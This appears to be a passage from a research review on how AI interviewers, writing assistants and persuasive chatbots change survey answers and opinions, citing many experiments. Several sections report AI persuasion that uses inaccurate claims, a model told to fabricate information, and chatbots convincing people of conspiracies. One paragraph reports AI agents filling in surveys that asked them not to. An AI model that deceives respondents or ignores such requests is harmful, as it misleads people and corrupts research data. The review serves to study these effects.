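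Mummolo and Peterson also think demand effects are unlikely in automated surveys, since no researcher is present to give cues. A chatbot could reintroduce such cues because it reacts to what people say. A study that asks for the same rating before and after a chatbot argues about the subject also makes its purpose fairly obvious.

Later studies have also been mostly reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 people who received explicit cues about what the researchers expected. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* used strong hints to push the groups being compared in opposite directions. The hints never eliminated or reversed a real difference,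 but in larger online samples they did create differences where none should exist, which is a concern for anyone studying small effects.

A few studies have tested whether people change their answers more when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had the same chatbot argue for a policy with 1,500 people and varied only what they were told about it. Telling people that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect. If they had been changing their answers to please the researchers, this should have increased the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a chatbot argue against it. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale among those who knew the chatbot's aim and by 10.9 among those who didn't, a difference well within the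 margin of error. Both results count against a simple demand effect but don't rule one out, because a warning also makes people more wary, which could outweigh any wish to please.

### Placebo conversations and separate surveys

In their second study, Costello and colleagues had some people chat with a chatbot about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system as a placebo. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in this group and by 14.6 points among people whose chatbot argued against the theory.

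The placebo group matters because the study included only people who rated their belief at 50 or above. Some of them had probably given an unusually high rating that day and would have given a lower one the second time anyway. The placebo also accounts for the time that passed and for any effect of chatting with an AI. It doesn't account for demand, because someone who has just discussed cats has no reason to think the researchers want her to doubt the moon landing.

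A comparison group that chats about an unrelated subject, such as cats, isn't prompted to think about the main topic. A better comparison group thinks about the same topic without hearing the arguments. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism and included a group that did a reflection exercise instead of talking to the AI. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a neutral AI dialogue and textbook reading with a chatbot that tackled people's misconceptions.

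A placebo comparison can also be biased if more people drop out of one group than the other. In the study by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of the debunking group dropped out before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the placebo group. If those who left were the most annoyed by the arguments, the debunking conversation would seem more persuasive than it was. Counting everyone who left as unchanged still gave an effect of 12.5 points.

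The wording of the final question can encourage a demand effect. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the final question began "Given your conversation/reflection exercise we would like you to again consider", which signals that the researchers expect the conversation to matter. But the study also included unrelated questions, on topics such as climate change, so that the question about feminism stood out less. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also used distractor questions.

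A stronger precaution is to ask the outcome question in a separate survey, which another organisation sends a few days later without mentioning the chat. Politeness towards the chatbot should then have little effect on the answers, and few people will guess the survey's purpose. But the topic could still be fresher in their minds than usual. The researchers must also hide the connection until the study is over, and some people will ignore the second survey.

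### Asking earlier, and asking again later

Asking people again weeks or months later gives the effects of politeness and salience time to fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that an average shift of 12.9 percentage points after political conversations with AI had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. They argue that people who only wanted to please the researchers would not still give different answers after so long. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect changed beliefs. The 11 points that disappeared could have come from politeness or salience, or from sincere changes of mind that later reversed.

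Over shorter periods, people may remember their last answer and repeat it. This is a possible weakness of *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which moral judgments remained different after 14 days. One way to avoid this is to ask about something new. After a debunking conversation, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) asked about a different conspiracy theory that had emerged since, so people had no earlier answer to repeat.

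One analysis in that study tests whether the people whose beliefs moved most during the first session were less likely to believe the later theory. As the paper acknowledges, this association is not a causal effect. A participant who worked out the study's purpose during the chat might give the answers the researchers seemed to want, both at the end of the session and at the follow-up. Comparing everyone assigned to the debunking conversation with everyone assigned to the comparison group avoids this problem, as long as similar people return from each group. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, 20% of the neutral dialogue group had dropped out after two months, compared with 8% of the textbook group.

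Researchers can also vary when they ask the first question. In the usual procedure for studying conspiracy beliefs, people explain their evidence, rate their belief and then talk to the chatbot. Explaining the evidence might affect the rating, as the AI interview about immigration apparently did. Costello and colleagues therefore had one group rate their belief before explaining their evidence. That group's average rating was 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the usual order, and the conversation then reduced belief by about the same amount in both groups.

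The first of these comparisons may understate the effect of explaining. If a participant's confidence fell from 55 to 45 because she described her evidence, the study excluded her under the usual order but kept her if she gave her rating first. The sample was also too small to detect a difference of less than about six points between the two reductions.

A first rating gives people something to be consistent with, so perhaps some participants should not give one. An influential article by Scott Clifford and colleagues found that asking before and after a treatment does little harm, and recommended doing it whenever possible. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion is based on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey takers. Researchers can check whether the first rating affects their own results by omitting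 it for a random part of the sample.

### Indirect questions and paid answers

In a list experiment, respondents don't have to reveal their individual answers to the sensitive question. The guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, from the research network EGAP, includes this among several indirect methods. For example, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "Tariffs should be higher". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the extra statement. Researchers would measure the effect of a conversation by comparing this percentage between people who had the conversation and people who had a placebo.

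This method reduces embarrassment more than it reduces demand effects, because someone who wants to help the study can still add one to her count. It also needs a very large sample, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, measuring the effect of a conversation this way takes about 16 times as many people as asking a yes-or-no question directly.

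Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to say what they think is true. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study by John Bullock and colleagues in which small payments halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Much of the original gap may therefore have reflected party loyalty rather than different beliefs. After people discuss tariffs with a chatbot, a researcher could pay them for correctly stating how much prices rose after the last tariff increase. If they still repeat a false figure from the chatbot, they probably believe it.

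Researchers can't pay participants for correct answers about whether tariffs are good, because that is an opinion and has no correct answer. Payment can also distort what people report, because they respond to whatever it rewards. When Mummolo and Peterson offered participants 25 cents for answers that supported a hypothesis, participants gave more of those answers. Similarly, participants who think the chatbot's claims will be marked correct may repeat them for the money without believing them.

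### The petition experiments

Behaviour seems a stronger test, because acting takes more effort than ticking a box. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it, then had a typed conversation with an AI that lasted about seven minutes on average.

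The AI was instructed to persuade most people to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth had a placebo conversation about topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then rated their support again and had the chance to sign. To sign, people had to go to a separate web page, enter their full name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step, and the signatures went to the real petitions.

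In the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. In the second experiment, with 9,950 responses and new instructions for the AI, signing rose by 19.7 points, but support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

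Conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions of the conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

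The contrast is clearest for instructions to supply facts about the issue. In the first experiment, these raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the effects on signing were almost equal (12 and 13 points). In the second, they were among the best at changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points). An AI that could combine all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points).

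A correlation near zero across so few versions is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. A correlation would also be hard to detect because the strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce more than half that range. The results for factual instructions are more convincing because the same contrast appeared in both experiments.

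Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI persuaded some people and mobilised others. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Suppose half the sample already supports a petition and 40% of those supporters would sign it after a placebo chat. If a persuasive chat raises that to 70%, the share of the whole sample that signs rises by 15 percentage points, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

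A signature is therefore not a purer measure of belief, because it depends on whether someone asks for it, how much effort signing takes and whether the person minds follow-up emails, as well as on what she thinks of the cause. It can also reflect a demand effect, because participants were in a paid study and the AI had just spent several minutes encouraging them to sign. Conversely, someone whose view has changed may refuse to sign because she never gives out her email address.

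Attitude ratings have the opposite weakness, since people can change them without committing to anything. The right measure depends on the research question. A campaign that wants signatures should count them, but a pollster studying public opinion should not infer it from signatures.

### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI interviews about tariffs change what people report, what they believe, or both. A week before the interviews, participants fill in a web survey with a question about tariffs among twenty others. She then randomly assigns them to four groups.

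| Group | Before the final tariff question |
|---|---|
| Web form | No conversation |
| Placebo | AI chat about cats and dogs |
| Human interviewer | Ten-minute typed interview about tariffs |
| AI interviewer | The same interview, with one of several prompts chosen at random |

The prompts should differ in whether they ask about the other side of the issue. Half the people in each interview group answer the final question in the chat, and the other half answer it on a web form that their interviewer can't see. Everyone in the placebo and web-form groups uses the form.

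A month later, another organisation sends everyone the same web survey, which doesn't mention the interviews. Because everybody answers in the same format, a mode effect can't explain a difference between the groups. The survey ends with two real petitions, one for higher tariffs and one against. If the interviews only made people more willing to act, both petitions should gain signatures. If the interviews changed opinions, the balance of signatures should shift.

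The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d SD between two groups of equal size, at the 5% significance level, she needs

**n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²**

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample size. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034 SD. The table covers most of the range between these two effects.

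| Difference between groups | People per group | A similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 SD | 128 | One openly persuasive conversation |
| 0.18 SD | 484 | AI interview before the immigration question |
| 0.13 SD | 928 | Gap between weak "more" and "less" hints |
| 0.05 SD | About 6,270 | Slightly more than eight weeks of covert persuasion |

The follow-up is much harder to interpret if effects fade. If a shift of 0.35 SD faded as much in a month as the effects of the political conversations did in five to ten months, only about 0.05 SD would remain. With 128 people per group, the researcher would have about a 7% chance of detecting it. She would probably find a clear effect on the day and no detectable effect a month later, and might wrongly conclude that only the reported answers had changed. With 6,270 people per group, an estimate of zero would at least rule out effects larger than about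 0.035 SD.

Those numbers are for people who complete the follow-up, so if a fifth drop out, she must start with about 7,840 per group. But if people's answers in the survey from the week before have a correlation of 0.7 with their later answers, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves the number she needs.

To draw conclusions about AI interviews in general, the researcher also needs enough prompts. If prompts account for just 0.1% of the variance in answers (ρ = 0.001), an AI group with four prompts can never provide more information than 4,000 independent respondents, fewer than the 6,270 needed. With twenty prompts, about 9,100 people in the AI group would be enough. Human interviewers need to be randomly assigned, and the sample size needs a similar allowance for differences between them. Conducting 6,270 ten-minute human interviews would take more than 1,000 hours. She could instead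 compare 500 human interviews with a large AI group, which would detect a difference of about 0.13 SD before allowing for differences between interviewers.

The table shows how she might interpret the AI group's results, compared with the placebo group.

| Final question in the chat | Separate form, same day | A month later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | No shift | No shift | A changed report: people edited their answers for the interviewer |
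| Shift | Shift | No shift | Salience, a demand effect, or a change of belief that faded |
| Shift | Shift | Shift, and the balance of petitions moves the same way | A changed belief |

If the human interviews produce the same shift as the AI ones, the likely cause is talking about tariffs at length. If the shift appears with only one prompt, the cause is probably something in that prompt.

The pattern in the middle row is the hardest to explain, but the researcher can narrow down the possible explanations. In the follow-up survey, she could show a random half of each group a short, balanced reminder about jobs and prices just before the tariff question. If the reminder moves the interview and placebo groups to the same answer, the interview probably did little more than bring jobs and prices to mind. If the reminder brings back the original shift only among people who had the interview,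 they probably kept something from it, such as a new reason or a different sense of how much prices matter.

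## Writing assistants that suggest the words

A writing assistant suggests words to a respondent while she is still thinking, whereas an interviewer, human or AI, leaves her to find her own. If she types "Higher tariffs would" and pauses, an autocomplete tool might suggest "protect factory jobs", and she can accept the phrase with one keystroke, change it or type something else. If most of the tool's suggestions favour tariffs, they may shift what she writes and then her opinion.

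### How a suggestion could change an opinion

The simplest explanation for a change in the writer's opinion is exposure to arguments. The suggestion gives her a reason she hadn't thought of, which would have affected her just as much if she had read it in a list. Another explanation is self-perception theory, in which people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly from what they have done. A respondent who has just produced a paragraph in favour of tariffs may conclude that she favours them.

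In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favored one side, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had finished a thought. One writer said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, usually kept it if they did, and added examples from their own lives.

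In the four-stage scheme of answering, the tool's suggestions replace part of the retrieval stage. A writer can agree with every sentence she accepts and still produce a one-sided text, because the tool determined which points came up. One person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

### The first demonstration

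*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that suggested text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

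The posts shifted by about 0.5 SD, more than twice as much as the survey answers. Convenience explains part of this shift, since it was largest among people who wrote quickly, but posts by people who spent four to six minutes on the task still shifted by 0.34 SD.

The experiment had no group that read the same arguments without the tool, so it could not separate the effect of reading the arguments from the effect of writing. Jakesch and colleagues point out that persuasion by argument should build gradually, whereas the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence against persuasion by argument, because the first sentence could already contain words the participant had accepted from the assistant.

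### Autocomplete compared with a list of arguments

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues added the missing group in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people, both preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans in advance). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

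In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones.

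On a five-point scale, people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that difference would be about 0.4 standard deviations. Autocomplete also shifted answers more than the list of arguments did, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole effect.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people working the AI's viewpoints into their writing. Attention could also contribute. People can skim a list, but a suggestion at the cursor is hard to ignore and appears when the writer needs something to say. Researchers could test this by showing the same suggestions at the same moments without letting people insert them. If the shift stayed the same size, inserting the words would add little to the effect.

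About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. That seems to be evidence against self-perception, but a suggestion can affect what people write even when they don't accept it. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people who saw a suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about that topic in words they typed themselves. Part of this association may come from the writer's influence on the suggestions, because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has already begun. Still, some interviewees said they rejected a suggestion and then wrote about the same idea, sometimes to argue against it.

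In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 suggested text that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People with the tool moved from the opinions they had given weeks earlier towards the AI's position, while people who wrote alone did not.

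Roughly three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### Why warnings did not help

The researchers warned some people in the second experiment about the tool's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step detectably reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

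The experiment doesn't show why the warnings and explanations failed, but the interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest a reason. A warning about misinformation prompts people to check whether a claim is true, but a biased suggestion can be true and still crowd out the points on the other side. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they couldn't evaluate arguments that the tool never offered. An explanation after the essay reaches the writer when the suggested arguments are already in her text and fresh in her mind. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion.

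The warnings may also have had a small effect that the experiment did not detect. If the 1,097 people were split evenly among four groups (writing alone, unwarned, warned and debriefed), each group had about 274 members. Even if adjusting for earlier opinions halved the required sample, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 SD or more. A warning that reduced a 0.4 SD shift by a quarter, or 0.1 SD, would probably have gone undetected.

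### What a survey straight after the essay can show

Because the researchers assigned the tool at random, the survey is good evidence that it changed people's reported answers. The survey can't show that their beliefs changed for long, because both experiments measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci lists three possible mechanisms, which differ in what they imply about belief:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** people consciously adjust their rating to match what they have just written. The change may go no further than the reported answer.
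- **Biased scanning:** the suggested arguments are easier to bring to mind. The effect should fade as other considerations return.
- **Self-perception:** people infer their attitude from their text. This could last, at least until they write or hear something different.

All three predict the same shift on the day, so only a later, separate survey could help tell them apart. It is also unknown whether months of daily autocomplete would increase the effect or whether people would get used to it.

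### Respondents who bring their own chatbot

In these experiments the researchers supplied the assistant, but some survey respondents now use their own to answer open-ended questions. Estimates of the share who do so range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers have measured different things on different platforms.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They report that 34% had ever used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The share of answers written with a model's help is probably much smaller. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, adds that fewer than 10% used one very often, and that the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

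Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use in responses to a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the Prolific figure could plausibly be anything from 3% to 19%. Many of the Mechanical Turk responses came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were coordinated.

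A larger study found far fewer signs of AI use, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in a low figure. But both studies found large differences between suppliers, so a single overall rate is of little use to a researcher choosing where to recruit.

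### How the answers change

Answers written with AI tend to be longer and more alike. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data. The answers they suspected were written with AI had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest, but resembled one another more closely. Of the suspected answers, 11% asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the others. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), two participants who were asked for a specific experience both began "At work, I was tasked with" and then described problems with CSV files.

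Xu and Malkin also found that suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore almost entirely between two websites, and careless clicking on one of them could produce the same differences.

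Zhang, Xu and Alvero avoided this problem by comparing AI-generated answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups, while the human answers used more emotional and sometimes dehumanizing language. AI use could therefore make the public look more tolerant than it is.

Chatbot use could also create false differences between groups. Suppose 30% of both Democrats and Republicans would write something hostile about immigrants, and a chatbot never does. If 10% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans use one to write their answers, the survey will record hostile answers from 27% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. These rates of use are invented, but Republicans in the Prolific survey were more likely than others to report using AI.

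### Detecting AI-written answers

Copying and pasting was the most useful sign of AI use in the drone survey. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied a question and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, people who pasted text at least once for every open question, and people who admitted to using AI. On Prolific, they flagged five of the 150 people for pasting, but nobody admitted to using AI. Suspected users took no less time than the others, so speed did not help identify them.

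Unusual questions also helped detect AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people. None of these signs proves AI use, and the researchers had no independent record of who had used it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) addresses that problem by testing on answers produced with known kinds of AI help, and finds that patterns across all of a person's answers also reveal AI use.

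Preventing AI use is harder. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27% still seemed to use AI. On Prolific, suspected cases fell from four in 50 to none when people were asked not to use AI, but the drop could be due to chance.

The same request had a clearer effect on AI agents that fill in web pages by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but never completed the version that asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the version with the request seven times, while Gemini's agent refused both versions every time. A determined user could probably instruct an agent to ignore the request, and newer agents may behave differently.

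### Whose opinion the text expresses

Detecting that an answer was pasted does not show whether the respondent agrees with it. She may have asked a chatbot to tidy up the wording of an opinion she firmly holds, or pasted an argument she never read.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a text can drift from its writer's opinion. In the study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposition. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

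Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the AI-assisted ones 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. A change in the writers' opinions can't explain the wording of the unedited paragraphs, because the model wrote them before the writers read them. A researcher who inferred opinions from these texts would find the public more polarized even if nobody had changed their mind.

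Telling writers about the distortion did not make them edit more. Training a system to choose AI paragraphs closer to the writer's stance reduced the distortion, but writers were less willing to accept those paragraphs.

AI editing can also push many people's texts in the same direction. The Next Web (2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote posts on contested topics. Even when instructed to keep the meaning, the models shifted posts towards gun control and against the death penalty, and different models produced similar shifts. If many respondents polish their answers with such tools, a larger sample will not remove the bias.

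A text the writer has approved may still affect what she thinks later. Of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. The model may have expressed their view more skilfully, or they may have begun to adopt the view they were reading. Asking them to rate the proposition again a month later, without the text, would help show which had happened.

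## Chatbots that argue for a position

A writing assistant shifts opinions as a side effect of helping someone write. Researchers have also instructed chatbots to change people's minds, either openly or covertly, which lets them measure the effect of argument itself.

### The standard experiment

Most of these studies share one design. A participant rates her agreement with a statement, such as "Britain should raise tariffs on imported steel", from 0 to 100. A computer assigns her at random either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group, whose members have no such conversation or chat about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

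**effect = average final rating after the argument − average final rating in the control group**

Suppose both groups start at 50, the group given the argument ends at 61, and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points rather than 11, because ratings would have risen by 2 points without any argument.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design on the largest scale. Its three experiments, published in *Science*, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Among people who had disagreed at the start, and so had more room to move, the shift was 15.2 points. Answers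 to similar questions in a later British experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 26 points, which would make the average effect about 0.36 SD.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation shifted opinions by 2.94 points more than the message when GPT-4o produced both, and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5. Those gains were 41% and 52% of the messages' effects, so each message must have moved opinions by about 7 points. A short text therefore had around two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The rest may come from the chatbot's ability to answer objections, or just from participants spending nine minutes on the argument instead of one.

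Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.59 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.50 points, so how a company refines a model after its initial training can matter more than scale. That 3.50-point gap is about 0.13 SD, close to the 0.14 SD that would typically separate two interviewers at ρ = 0.01. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

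### Facts, persuasion and accuracy

Each chatbot followed one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points. Recasting an argument in the listener's own moral terms and "deep canvassing", which relies on long and sympathetic conversation, are both techniques from research on human persuasion, and both did worse than the simplest instructions.

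Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and the effect averaged 0.76, but each correlation was calculated across only eight sets of instructions, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the instructions, so we can be confident that asking for facts made the chatbots more persuasive. It is less certain that the number of claims was the reason, since the same instruction may also change the length and tone of the replies.

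When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more errors. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Participants still received about twice as many accurate claims. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

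False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, though, because the change in instructions raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

People may also fail to notice when a chatbot is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with a chatbot and answer those five again. When participants weren't told the correct answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them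 21% of the time, and the one that was always right 67%. People can seldom check political arguments against a known correct answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion in the study's conversations, so the advantage of facts may not extend to every kind of question.

The same method can also create false beliefs, since listeners can't easily tell good evidence from bad. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for or against it, and the arguments in favour convinced participants.

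Facts also matter when AI tries to change opinions of political candidates. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) reported tests of AI persuasion on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises their finding as persuasion through relevant facts and evidence. In the Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues also had the AI argue without factual claims, and it was much less persuasive. This is better evidence than a correlation between persuasion and the number of claims, because the researchers removed the facts deliberately. However, people who come to like a candidate more may not vote for them, just as changes in attitude did not predict who signed in the petition experiments.

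### Removing possible causes one at a time

The most thorough attempt to explain why AI arguments work concerns conspiracy theories, which people rarely give up when corrected. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 believers each discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in it fell by about 20%. The model's evidence might explain the drop, but so might participants' trust in the model as a neutral source, their enjoyment of a patient conversation, or the way the researchers measured belief.

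Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. A language model condensed each participant's theory and evidence into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the first experiment, 1,290 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation.

| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief (95% interval) |
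|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argued against the theory with evidence | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just the facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Overt | Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Adversarial | Presented the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
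| Belief first | Asked for the rating before people explained their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| Abstracted statement | Left people's evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

The abstracted statement leaves out the specific evidence a participant gives for a theory. Suppose she thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave. If the statement she rates mentions the flag, and the AI explains that a horizontal rod held it out, her rating may fall even though she still thinks the landing was faked. If this explained the effect, the effect should shrink when statements leave out such evidence. It didn't, which suggests that people changed their minds about the theory and not only about one piece of evidence.

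Removing facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In nine out of ten conversations, it asked people in its first message to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline version.

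The first experiment had no placebo group, but in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points after the placebo chats. If belief in the first experiment would have fallen by the same amount anyway, the baseline conversation reduced it by 9.5 points and the version without facts reduced it by 2.4. Removing evidence and argument would then have removed about three-quarters of the effect.

The study doesn't rule out the other explanations. Each comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the total effect, so neutrality or warmth might each contribute a point or two. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including specific claims, citations and logical argument, so the study can't show which mattered most.

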